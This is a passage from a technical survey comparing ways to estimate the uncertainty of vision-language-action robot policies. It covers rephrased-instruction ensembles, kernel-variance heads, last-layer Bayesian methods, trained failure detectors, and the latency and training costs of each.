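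The problem varies between tasks. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's own steering method, π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of runs on the Object suite, 79.0% on Spatial and 69.4% on Long, but only 5.4% on Goal. All ten Goal tasks use the same scene, so the policy can't tell from the images which one to perform. In the other suites, the scene often reveals the task, so agreement between wordings is weak evidence that the policy has understood the instruction.

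Zhou and colleagues report that policies barely react to nonsense instructions but are severely sensitive to small paraphrases. These findings are compatible if they come from different tasks, or if the words affect the details of a movement without determining its goal. In the second case, a prompt ensemble would show some disagreement, but it would mostly reflect irrelevant effects of wording.

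A designer could check for this by adding an instruction with a different meaning. If "pick up the tomato sauce" produces nearly the same action as "pick up the alphabet soup", agreement among rephrasings of either instruction should not count as confidence. The check requires one more run of the policy and a second task that is possible in the scene. It would not help with failures unrelated to language. A policy that follows every instruction correctly in normal conditions could still reach for the empty spot under all 20 wordings in the scene without the salad dressing bottle.

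### Comparing two policies on altered instructions

A full ensemble can also respond to unfamiliar wording, without rephrasing at run time. Römer and colleagues wrote five versions of the instruction for each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Long, starting with the original and altering it more each time. For example, "Put both moka pots on the stove" became "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". For each version, they measured SmolVLA's success rate and the velocity-field disagreement between two members.

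Of the scores compared, velocity-field disagreement rose most consistently as success fell. Both ensemble members received the same wording each time, so the score came from differences in their weights. The evidence is limited to one policy and five levels of alteration, and some of the changes affected more than the wording. For example, "Transfer the soup cans to the basket" replaced an instruction that named the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce. The failure-detection test left out changed instructions, so it is also unclear whether the score can identify the failures among runs with altered wording.

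Still, the result weakens the case for a prompt ensemble when a second trained member is available. That member can respond to unfamiliar objects as well as unfamiliar words, and some scores based on a single policy's internal features may detect unfamiliar instructions too. Rephrasing is most useful when the policy's owner can't train another member or inspect those features.

### Altering the images instead

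Image augmentation applies the same idea to camera images. The robot makes several altered copies of an image, for example with different brightness, and compares the resulting actions. Römer and colleagues mention altered inputs as an option that works with most network designs, and Zollo and Zemel suggest lighting changes and added distractor objects for future work on VLAs. Neither group tested image augmentation on a robot policy.

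Image augmentation has a better chance of detecting visual failures than rephrasing does, because policies clearly depend on their cameras. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. But it is hard to find alterations that affect the policy and leave the correct action unchanged. Brightness is easy to alter, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only 11 points under new lighting, compared with 37 when the camera moved. Shifting or cropping an image resembles a small camera movement, but it also moves the objects in view, so a different action may be correct. If training included the same alterations, the policy has learned to ignore them, and its predicted actions will tend to agree across the altered images even in scenes where it fails.

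Researchers also estimate the uncertainty of language models by rephrasing a question several times and checking whether the answers still mean the same thing. A language model can write out every answer in full before anyone relies on it, but a robot can't carry out 20 complete movements and then choose one. It has to compare short action chunks, in which a small numerical difference may decide whether a grasp succeeds. A VLA can also infer its task from images, so consistent actions are weaker evidence of understanding than consistent answers to a text-only question.

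### When wordings can share computation

All the wordings use the same images, so the policy may be able to process the images only once. This depends on which other tokens each token can attend to, meaning which ones the transformer can use when updating it. In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction, and each token attends only to earlier ones. The instruction therefore can't affect the image tokens, and the policy can store their keys and values once and reuse them for every wording. With 500 image tokens and 20 tokens per instruction, processing 20 wordings separately involves 10,400 tokens, while sharing the images involves 900. The policy must still generate seven action tokens for each wording, but a graphics card can do this for all of them in one batch.

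In π0, the image and instruction tokens attend to each other, so the first transformer layer mixes information from the text into the image tokens, and the later layers have to run again for each wording of the instruction. The same is true if the instruction comes before the images. In both cases the policy can reuse only the output of the image encoder, which runs before the transformer and doesn't receive the text.

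Reuse also saves less in flow-matching policies, because the action part has to run for every wording at each integration step. On Römer and colleagues' hardware, SmolVLA took 170 ms to generate a chunk, and the vision-language part took only about 25 ms of that. The extra time hardly matters for a single estimate before the first movement, because the arm is still at rest and a language model can prepare the rephrasings in advance. It matters much more if the robot has to repeat the comparison for every new chunk.

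## The case for scoring one policy without comparing several versions

Ensembles, noisy copies and rephrased instructions all estimate uncertainty by comparing several outputs. Keller and colleagues question whether the comparison is necessary. If disagreement among outputs is only an indirect sign of how well the demonstrations cover a situation, a robot could measure that coverage directly from the internal features a single policy already computes.

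Other methods also score a single policy. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues calculate how uncertainty about a policy's last layer affects the actions it generates. *SAFE* trains a small detector network on recorded successes and failures.

### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

Keller and colleagues add a kernel-variance head to a trained policy without changing the policy itself. The head takes an embedding, a vector of the policy's internal features for one observation, and computes its distance from the embeddings of a support set of observations from the training demonstrations. Scoring situations before the robot moves requires only the first observation of each demonstration, about 1,500 in total. Scoring situations during a run uses every tenth frame, about 10,000 observations.

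For an embedding z and support embeddings Z, the score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z), with k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ² )

The kernel k measures the similarity between two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth ℓ. K contains the similarities between all pairs of support embeddings, and λ is a small constant that represents noise.

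The formula is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. If we drew many smooth functions at random and kept those that pass close to known values at the support points, they would agree near those points and spread out elsewhere, and u is the variance of their values at z. This resembles an ensemble with infinitely many members, except that the members are generic functions of the policy's features instead of robot policies. The known values do not appear in the formula, so the head needs neither the demonstrated actions nor the outcome of any run.

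For example, suppose embeddings have one dimension and the demonstrations lie at 0 and 1. With ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the scores are as follows.

| Position z | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest demonstration | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Score u(z) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The points at 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from their nearest demonstration, but the point at 0.5 scores lower because it has demonstrations on both sides. A new demonstration at 2 would reduce the score there from 0.55 to about 0.01 as soon as the head included it.

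Keller and colleagues tested two main heads on SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses the final features of the vision-language part, averaged over each camera's tokens and over the instruction, and eight numbers describing the robot's state. KV-DEC uses the action part's features at the ninth of its ten integration steps, always starting from the same noise. Both heads rescale the features before computing distances so that no group of strongly varying or correlated features dominates the result.

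### Comparison with a two-policy ensemble

The comparison repeats the LIBERO-10 experiment of Römer and colleagues, using their released code and three random seeds. It covers the rank correlation between uncertainty and task success, the success rate after 15 rounds of requesting new demonstrations, and a referral test.

In the referral test, a stronger policy trained on all the tasks takes over in the starting situations where the original policy is most uncertain. For example, if the original policy succeeds in 20% of runs from one situation and 80% from another, and the stronger policy succeeds in 80% from both, referring the first situation raises average success from 50% to 80%. Referring the second leaves it at 50%, and choosing at random gives 65% on average. The normalized gain is averaged over every possible share of referred situations and scaled so that random referral scores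 0 and the best possible order scores 1.

| Score | Policies trained | Rank correlation | Success after 15 rounds | Normalized referral gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 1 | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.50 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 0.75 | 61.8% | 0.51 |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 61.9% | 0.48 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 64.4% | 0.42 |
| ACE | 1 | 0.43 | not tested | 0.29 |
| Random choice | 1 | – | 54.7% | 0 |

KV-CTX did slightly better than velocity-field disagreement (VFD) on all three measures, but the 95% intervals for the differences in correlation and referral gain include zero. The gap in final success is 3.8 points, about two standard errors, which is not significant with three runs per method. Keller and colleagues also caution that three seeds are too few to show that the methods are equivalent. The results show only that a second policy brought no visible benefit in this test. The test is also fairly easy,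 since counting each task's demonstrations gave an even higher rank correlation.

The replication confirmed most of the original results. The seven scores Römer and colleagues had compared ranked in the same order, and the correlation for VFD was slightly higher than the original 0.71. Random selection and GU reached almost the same final success as before, but VFD reached 61.9%, compared with 67.1% in the original study. Keller and colleagues suggest that variation between training runs may explain this difference. If the original figure better reflects VFD's usual performance, VFD would be slightly ahead of KV-CTX.

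Part of the kernel heads' gain may come from avoiding repeated demonstrations. The selection procedure can request demonstrations that the policy already has. A kernel head assigns almost no uncertainty to these, so all 75 of its requests returned new demonstrations. VFD obtained 69 on average, GU 63 and random selection 46. A rule against requesting the same demonstration twice would give the other methods this benefit too.

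### Finding which input is unfamiliar

A head can also use the features of a single input, taken before the transformer mixes the inputs. This shows which input is unusual, while VFD gives one number for the whole observation. Keller and colleagues altered starting observations in 17 ways and measured how well each score separated altered from unaltered ones. In the table, an AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, regardless of whether the policy then failed.

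| Alteration | Main camera head | Wrist camera head | Instruction head | State head | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One typo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Main camera shifted 4 cm and turned by 6° | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
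| Arm joints offset | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects not in the scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The values of 0.50 mostly follow from the design, because a head cannot respond to an input it doesn't receive. In the last row, the instruction and the scene are both familiar and only their combination is new, so none of the four single-input heads responds, while scores for the whole policy do. Over all 17 alterations, the average AUROC was 0.86 for KV-DEC, 0.81 for KV-CTX and 0.80 for VFD.

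Keller and colleagues suggest using the single-input heads to guide assistance, for example by asking someone to check the wrist camera or rephrase the instruction. But more heads also mean more false alarms. If four heads each independently raised a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, about 19% of successful runs would have at least one. Limiting the total to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.25% per head. With conformal prediction, that takes at least 79 successful calibration runs, compared with 19 for a 5% rate.

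### A posterior over the last layer

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues estimate how much the policy's actions could vary given uncertainty about its weights, whereas a kernel-variance head does not depend on what the policy would do. They use the Laplace approximation, as some Bayesian adapters do. To keep the computation manageable, they apply it only to the last layer and treat the other weights as fixed.

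Many flow-matching policies have a linear last layer, which multiplies a feature vector φ by a weight matrix to produce the velocity. With squared-error training, the variance of one velocity component is then

γ² = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ

where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors from the training data and λ comes from the prior on the weights. Suppose there are two features and λ is 1. If the squared values of the first feature add up to 99 over the training data, an observation that activates only this feature, with strength 1, has a variance of 1/100. If the second feature was never active in training, an observation that activates only that one has a variance of 1.

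When λ is 1, this formula is the kernel-variance score with the dot product of two feature vectors in place of the Gaussian kernel. Both therefore measure how well the training data cover the features. However, the Laplace variance applies to a velocity, so finding the uncertainty of the finished action chunk requires a further calculation.

### How BayesDiff loses its variance

BayesDiff, an earlier method designed for diffusion models, tracks the mean and variance of the sample through every generation step, adding the uncertainty from the last layer each time. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that when BayesDiff is applied to flow matching, its total variance is at most a constant divided by T, the number of integration steps. Using more steps makes the actions more accurate but pushes the estimated uncertainty towards zero.

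BayesDiff treats the errors caused by weight uncertainty as independent from step to step. Suppose this uncertainty shifts the velocity by an unknown constant with variance 1, and each of the T steps moves the sample by 1/T times the velocity. An ensemble member keeps the same weights throughout, so its errors all point in the same direction and add up to the full shift, with a variance of 1. Under BayesDiff's assumption, the errors would partly cancel. Each step would contribute a variance of 1/T², for a total of 1/T, which is 0.1 for ten steps and 0.01 for a hundred.

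Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), the method that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues propose, also tracks the covariance C between the sample and the weights. In one dimension, with P for the sample's variance and Σ for the variance of the weight, the updates are

C_new = A·C + B·Σ

P_new = A²·P + 2AB·C + B²·Σ

where A is the effect of a small change in the sample on the next sample, and B is the effect of a small change in the weight. In the example, A and Σ are 1 and B is 1/T. With two steps, the first gives C = 1/2 and P = 1/4. The second gives P = 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1, which is correct. Without the middle term, which contains C, the result would be 1/2.

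Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested BayesDiff and CoMP on small policies for three robomimic tasks, using 50 integration steps. Their reference was the variance across 6,000 sampled versions of the last layer. BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of that variance, while CoMP came within 0.2% of it. This shows that CoMP represents the last-layer posterior accurately, but it doesn't show that this posterior captures the policy's uncertainty.

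BayesDiff changed the ranking of observations as well as reducing their scores. Reducing every score by the same factor would hardly matter, because an alarm threshold could be reduced to match. Of the observations that the reference ranked most or least uncertain, BayesDiff placed at most 40% in the correct group, compared with 77% to 93% for CoMP. The number of steps also affected which demonstrations BayesDiff selected for fine-tuning. At ten steps its choices raised success by 2.7 points over random selection, and at 50 steps they lowered it by 2.9. The gain from CoMP-UKF, the better version of CoMP, stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 points. These gains varied by two to four points between training runs, so the trend is more informative than any single value.

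### Failure detection and running time

The failure tests used the robomimic policies with shifted starting positions, at 350 runs per task. They also used π0.5 on nine LIBERO-90 tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data, at 50 runs per task. Each threshold came from 20 successful runs. CoMP-EKF uses derivatives to approximate how the sample moves, while CoMP-UKF sends a set of test points through the network. In the table, CoMP also uses the policy's image and language features, while the other single-policy methods use only the ordinary last-layer features.

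| Method | Policies trained | Balanced accuracy, robomimic | Balanced accuracy, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD, separately trained members | 2 | 0.831 | not tested |
| CoMP-UKF | 1 | 0.773 | 0.794 |
| VFD, sampled last layers | 1 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| GU, sampled last layers | 1 | 0.738 | 0.770 |
| CoMP-EKF | 1 | 0.760 | 0.679 |
| BayesDiff | 1 | 0.652 | 0.633 |

On robomimic, adding a second trained policy improved results by about six points. This is the clearest evidence here for a full ensemble, although the policies have only 29 million parameters and were trained separately instead of from a shared checkpoint. The LIBERO-90 experiments used a large policy but did not include a trained ensemble for comparison.

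The advantage of CoMP-UKF over sampling is also uncertain. An ordinary comparison of sampled last layers with the same extra features reached 0.772 on robomimic with 225 samples, almost the same as CoMP-UKF, and 0.763 on LIBERO-90 with 141 samples. CoMP is meant to calculate the spread that such samples estimate, so CoMP-UKF's better result on LIBERO-90 is surprising. Sampling noise may explain part of the gap.

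CoMP needs only one trained policy, but computing its score takes more work than an ordinary run. At every integration step, CoMP-UKF evaluates the action part of the policy at 2D + 1 points, where D is the number of values in the action chunk. π0.5's ten-action chunks require 141 points, and SmolVLA's 50-action chunks require 701. On an A100 graphics card, a decision took 1.85 seconds with π0.5 and 3.38 seconds with SmolVLA. Even the fastest last-layer method in the comparison took half a second. The time matters less when choosing demonstrations, because the robot isn't waiting for the result.

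### Learning from recorded failures

Coverage and weight uncertainty are both indirect guides to failure. *SAFE* instead trains a detector on examples to predict failure from the policy's final-layer features, which the policy then converts into tokens or velocities. In a two-dimensional plot, the features of failing runs from different LIBERO tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that one detector could work across tasks.

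There are two versions, both with only one or two layers. SAFE-MLP gives each observation a value between 0 and 1 and adds these values up over the run:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e_t is the feature vector at step t, g is the small network and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of these values, so ten observations at 0.1 give a score of 1 and ten at 0.9 give a score of 9. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. Training requires only the outcome of each run, not the moment when the robot went wrong.

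On LIBERO-10, the detector was trained on seven tasks and tested on three new ones. SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, had three training tasks and one new task for each of two robots. The comparison included token probabilities, the variance of ten sampled actions, the consistency of successive chunks, and several distance and novelty scores that also used the failed runs. The table shows AUROC on the new tasks.

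| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 (cosine distance) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.853 (STAC) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.752 (variance of gripper commands) |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.747 (logpZO) |

SAFE-MLP averaged 0.780 over the four rows, and the best single alternative, cosine distance, averaged 0.739. Much of the lead comes from SimplerEnv, which had few new tasks. In the two middle rows, a method based on sampled actions did slightly better than SAFE-MLP. None of the alternatives was an ensemble of trained policies, so the results don't show whether a trained detector can replace one. Run length may also help SAFE-MLP, since its score can only rise and failed runs often last longer. This is probably not the main explanation, because SAFE-LSTM did almost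 as well without adding up its scores.

The detector adds under a millisecond to each run of the policy, but its training data are hard to collect. For the real-robot test, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 runs in all. Failures in simulation use only computing time, but 390 failures on hardware can mean many dropped or damaged objects. Fine-tuning the policy also changes its features, so the detector might need new recordings after every update. After an update, a kernel-variance head only has to reprocess the demonstrations.

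### Combining novelty with recorded outcomes

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) combines the two approaches. It takes image and instruction features from the policy's vision-language part, compresses them to 64 numbers, and models the familiar ones as three Gaussian clusters. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest cluster, measured relative to the cluster's spread in each direction. A small network trained on the outcomes of past runs uses this score to decide whether the robot should act, first gather more information about the scene, or refuse the task.

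With π0, this method had an AUROC of 0.922 on LIBERO, compared with 0.822 for SAFE-MLP and 0.777 for logpZO. On LIBERO-PRO, the AUROCs were 0.941, 0.895 and 0.809, respectively. A network trained directly on the compressed features was much worse than the novelty score at choosing between the three options, so the distance measure itself was useful.

The LIBERO-PRO result may partly reflect how easily outcomes can be predicted from the kind of change made to the task. The unmodified π0 succeeded in 3% to 7% of runs with changed object positions, but in 73% to 93% with reworded instructions. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the kind of change, without distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same kind. The detector's decision also comes before the first movement, so it cannot take into account a grasp that slips later.

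### The reply: unfamiliar does not mean unable

Supporters of ensembles can answer that a policy may still succeed on inputs far from its training data, since an unfamiliar background may not change what the policy does. *SAFE* makes a similar objection to novelty detectors, arguing that a general-purpose robot often meets new tasks and that treating all of them as failures would be too restrictive.

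In experiments by Keller and colleagues, mild image noise raised the wrist camera head's score, with an AUROC of 0.82, but caused no observed loss of success. Among the alterations that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered success by less than 20 points and others made the policy fail every time. It detected some scene changes only moderately well, although they lowered success by about 40 points.

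Policies can also fail in familiar situations. Before the policy received new demonstrations, it failed in 12% to 30% of runs on the three LIBERO-10 tasks it had trained on, yet KV-CTX gave these tasks low uncertainty. More demonstrations of a task reduce the kernel score even if the policy never learns to perform it.

In these experiments, though, VFD had the same problem. For KV-DEC, KV-CTX and VFD, the rank correlation between how easily the score detected an alteration and how much that alteration reduced success was between 0.75 and 0.79. The earlier LIBERO-Plus results, in which VFD raised far fewer false alarms than novelty detectors, are better evidence for ensembles. Those experiments did not include kernel-variance heads, and nobody has yet measured how often these heads raise false alarms over complete runs.

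### What the features leave out

A single-policy score also depends on what the policy's features preserve. If an unfamiliar object has the same features as a familiar one, the distance between them is zero and the unfamiliar object appears fully covered. Researchers call this feature collapse. It can happen because training favors features that help predict actions in the demonstrations and does nothing to preserve other differences.

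Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found signs of this in π0.5. They gave it specific, ordinary and vague instructions for ten tabletop tasks, such as placing a banana in a bowl, while keeping the images the same. Scores based on the last layer's own features hardly changed as the instructions became vaguer. They then added the policy's image and language features to the last layer's inputs, with weights of zero. The zero weights left every action unchanged, but the posterior still included uncertainty about them. With the extra features, nearly all the scores rose as the instructions became vaguer.

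A head can also lose information when it combines its inputs. KV-CTX failed to detect the 3 cm error in the reported gripper position, with an AUROC of 0.50, although its input includes the robot's state. The state makes up only eight of the input's 2,888 numbers, and the head compresses them all to 512 before measuring distance. The head that used only those eight numbers detected every case.

Separately trained policies can develop different features, so a difference that one ensemble member discards may still affect another. This is less likely when the members are fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint, and VFD detected the same position error with an AUROC of only 0.62. A trained detector also can't learn to recognise a failure from features that are the same in successful runs.

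## Whether the estimates can be computed while the robot moves

The most practical objection to comparing several models is that a robot can't do it while moving. The objection covers four problems: someone may have to train another model, the robot needs memory to store it, every score takes computing time, and the alarm may come too late to help. A method can avoid some of these problems and still have others. Adding noise to the weights, for example, requires no training, but a noisy copy takes as long to run as a trained ensemble member.

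### How long one run takes

The extra time needed to compute an uncertainty score matters only relative to the time the policy already takes. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed policies on two compact computers, a Jetson AGX Thor and an AMD Ryzen AI Max+. The table also includes times from other studies that used discrete graphics cards.

| Policy | Actions per run on the compact computers | Jetson AGX Thor | Ryzen AI Max+ | Graphics cards |
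|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 50 | 191 ms | 140 ms | 170 ms (RTX 5090), 56–174 ms (RTX 3090) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 250 ms | 495 ms | – |
| π0.5 | 50 | 405 ms | 781 ms | 68 ms (A100), 314 ms (RTX 4090) |
| OpenVLA | 1 | about 810 ms (calculated) | about 1,600 ms (calculated) | – |

The values for OpenVLA are estimates. Kim and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT generates 26 times as many actions per second as OpenVLA. If the same ratio holds on the Jetson, where OpenVLA-OFT needs 31 ms per action, OpenVLA would need about 0.8 seconds per action.

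Software can matter as much as hardware. *vla.cpp* (2026) ran SmolVLA on an RTX 3090 in 56 ms, while two PyTorch versions took 66 and 174 ms on the same card. Römer and colleagues needed 170 ms on the much newer RTX 5090, so their code probably limited the speed more than the card did. The 314 ms for π0.5 comes from *Faster and Better?* (2026), which switched compilation off. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), compiling the network and caching some inputs cut the time for one run from 515 to 283 ms and changed the predicted positions by at most 0.002 cm.

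Studies also differ in which steps they include when they measure latency. *TurboVLA* (2026) leaves out input preparation and communication. A robot that sends its images to a nearby computer has to wait for both, and *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) puts the delay from a local network at 10 to 20 ms. Latency ratios measured within one set-up are therefore more informative than latencies in milliseconds from different set-ups.

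### The time budget of an action chunk

A robot that takes 50 commands a second has a control period of 20 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports 76 ms for one run of π0 on an RTX 4090, so the policy can't produce each command separately in time. Producing a chunk of many commands in each run solves this. The time budget is then the control period times the number of commands the robot executes from each chunk.

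With synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions, stops, and waits for the next chunk. In the real-robot tests by Römer and colleagues, SmolVLA predicted 30 actions at a time and the arm executed 15 of them in one second. If the arm stands still while the model runs, a full cycle takes 1.17 seconds. If it also waits for an uncertainty score, the cycle is 8% longer with a two-member ensemble and 21% longer with a four-member ensemble.

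Asynchronous execution avoids the pause by starting the next run while the arm is still moving. In *SmolVLA* (2025), the robot keeps a queue of actions and requests a new chunk when the queue falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, it requests one after using about 30% of the queue.

The disadvantage is that the new chunk is computed from old images. As *VLASH* (2025) explains, if computing takes as long as Δ commands, a chunk planned for the K commands from time t onwards only starts at t + Δ, when the arm and the objects may have moved. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that switching to each new chunk without any correction causes jerky movements at the boundaries. One remedy holds fixed the actions that the robot will execute during the computation and generates the rest to fit them. Another trains the policy with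 simulated delays. Delay need not reduce success, since *FlashVLA* (2026) starts each computation one action early and reports 97.8% success on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for synchronous π0.5, at less than half the time per action.

An uncertainty score can arrive later than the action chunk it evaluates. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) compares the ensemble members at points the acting policy has already passed through, so it can run after the chunk has been generated. The robot could start moving after 170 ms and receive the score 89 ms later, during its second action. It has to wait for the score only if the operator wants every chunk checked before the arm moves.

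Asynchronous execution makes the threshold harder to set. Fixing some of the actions changes how the policy generates the others, and may also change how much the predictions disagree. The calibration runs should therefore use the same execution method that the robot will use later.

### The price of additional members

Römer and colleagues measured how much time several versions of VFD add and how accurately they detect failures. All versions use SmolVLA on an RTX 5090 and the same 152 real-robot runs. The table lists how many flow times the score uses and how many chunks, or samples, the policy generates at once.

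| Members | Flow times | Samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time | Control periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting policy alone | – | – | – | – | 170 ms | 2.6 |
| Four trained members | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 421 ms | 6.3 |
| Two trained members | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 259 ms | 3.9 |
| Two trained members | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 219 ms | 3.3 |
| Two trained members | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 202 ms | 3.0 |
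| Policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 199 ms | 3.0 |

The policy alone takes longer than one control period of 67 ms, and so do all of these versions. A chunk of ten actions lasts 667 ms, which is long enough to run even four ensemble members. If the robot executed only five actions per chunk, it would have 333 ms, enough for two members but not four.

The second member takes less time than the acting policy because it doesn't generate its own chunk. The acting policy needs one pass through its vision-language part, at about 25 ms, and ten velocity evaluations at about 14 ms each. A comparison member needs its own vision-language pass but only one to four velocity evaluations. With four evaluations, the total is about 81 ms, close to the measured 89 ms. Three comparison members take about three times as long as one, so they appear to run one after another.

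A four-member ensemble that compares velocities only at a single late flow time, s = 0.8, may be the most attractive version, though the table leaves it out. Römer and colleagues found that it was just as accurate. Three vision-language passes and three velocity evaluations should take about 120 ms, so the robot could keep the accuracy of 0.78 with roughly half the added time. Among the versions that need less training or computing, the drops in accuracy from 0.73 to 0.68 are small enough to be chance in a test of this size. The noisy copy saves a training run but almost no computing time.

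Larger policies leave less time to run an ensemble. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) finds that latency grows in proportion to model size. If the ratios measured for SmolVLA also held for π0.5 on the Jetson, two members would take about 620 ms and four about a second. Two would barely fit into a ten-action chunk, which lasts about 670 ms at 15 commands a second. *TurboVLA* reports a faster policy that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 with less than 1 GB of graphics memory, so four complete runs in a row would take 125 ms.

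### How late the alarm comes

A robot that scores once per chunk can't notice a problem until it takes new images. Suppose an object slips from the gripper just after the robot takes a chunk's images. With 15 actions per chunk at 15 commands a second, the next images come about a second later and the two-member score 259 ms after that. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel nearly 13 cm in that time. The fastest version in the table, the noisy copy, would shorten this delay by only 60 ms. Executing five actions per chunk would shorten it by two thirds of a second, but the robot would have to run the policy three times as often.

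Smoothing, such as Lee and Har's average over five chunks, adds more delay. If familiar chunks score 1, the threshold is 2 and the score rises to 2.5, the average doesn't pass the threshold until the fourth high score. With one-second chunks, that is three seconds after the first high score.

VFD's alarms on the real robot came later still, on average about halfway through the maximum run length. For the longest runs, which had 500 commands and took 33 seconds, that is about 17 seconds. Römer and colleagues count from the start of the run, so this includes time before anything went wrong. Even so, computing time is a small part of the delay, so a score that rises earlier would help more than one that is computed faster.

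A robot can also use uncertainty to decide how soon to look again. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026) estimate the uncertainty of each action in a chunk and stop execution where the running average rises most sharply. Their score, DUAC, uses derivatives of the velocity field to estimate how far the finished actions could still vary around one partly generated chunk. It needs only one policy and doesn't count having two good routes as uncertainty. A competing method, AAC, measures entropy across 20 sampled chunks. The table shows results for π0.5 on an A100, with LIBERO-PRO changes to object positions.

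| Method | Success | Time per decision | Decisions per run | Computing time per run (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten actions | 47.2% | 68 ms | 22.2 | 1.5 s |
| DUAC | 49.2% | 204 ms | 27.8 | 5.7 s |
| AAC | 48.7% | 583 ms | 30.6 | 17.8 s |

The runs average about 230 actions, which take 11.5 seconds at LIBERO's 20 commands a second. With AAC, the robot would spend more time computing than moving. DUAC fits into the time budget, but it triples the time per decision for a gain of two points.

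### Milliseconds or seconds per score?

Keller and colleagues report much longer times for the same kind of ensemble. They scored 500 starting situations with two SmolVLA policies and with their single-policy kernel heads.

| Score | GPU-minutes for 500 situations | Seconds per situation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| VFD | 38.8 | 4.7 |
| GU | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| KV-DEC | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| KV-CTX | 0.8 | 0.1 |

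VFD takes 4.7 seconds here, about 50 times the 89 ms it adds in the real-robot tests. Part of the gap arises because one group's 4.7 seconds covers everything, while the other's 89 ms excludes the acting policy's own run, which the robot needs anyway.

The two groups also use different versions of the score. Römer and colleagues time the simplified alarm version, while Keller and colleagues use the full version, in which both members generate chunks and evaluate every chunk at all ten steps. The full version requires two vision-language passes and, if each batch runs separately, 40 velocity evaluations. At the RTX 5090's speeds, this would take about 610 ms.

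That leaves a factor of seven or eight to explain. Keller and colleagues used older cards, an RTX 3090 or an A100, and timed whole jobs, including any loading of models and data. Loading can explain only a little, since the entire KV-CTX job took 0.1 seconds per situation. Slower code or more noise samples per situation may account for the rest. Their timings confirm that the version of VFD matters. The one-way score they used to choose demonstrations took 9.0 minutes for 379 candidates, or 1.4 seconds each.

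The kernel head's fifty-fold advantage applies to scoring many situations in advance. A moving robot must run the vision-language part anyway, and KV-CTX adds only a comparison with stored features. Replacing a two-member ensemble with the kernel head would save the robot in Römer and colleagues' tests at most 89 ms per chunk, about a third of its computing time.

### Training and memory

The difference in training time is larger and harder to avoid. In each round of new demonstrations, VFD required 43.8 extra GPU-minutes, 9.0 for scoring and 34.8 for updating the second policy, while KV-CTX required 1.0. Updating the acting policy takes about 37 minutes in both cases, so the ensemble roughly doubles the total. Over 15 rounds, VFD added 15 GPU-hours, including about four hours for the second policy's initial training, and KV-CTX added 15 GPU-minutes. An owner who wants only a failure alarm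 and never updates the policy has to train the second policy only once.

Memory is a constraint mainly for large policies. In the tests for *vla.cpp*, SmolVLA used about 1.3 GB of graphics memory and OpenVLA-OFT used 14 to 15 GB of system memory. A 24 GB graphics card can hold several copies of SmolVLA but not two of OpenVLA-OFT.

The next table compares the methods for SmolVLA. M marks measured values and C marks calculated ones. The calculated times are based on the 170 ms run on the RTX 5090 and assume that complete runs happen one after another.

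| Method | Extra training | Extra memory | Extra passes per score | Added time per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
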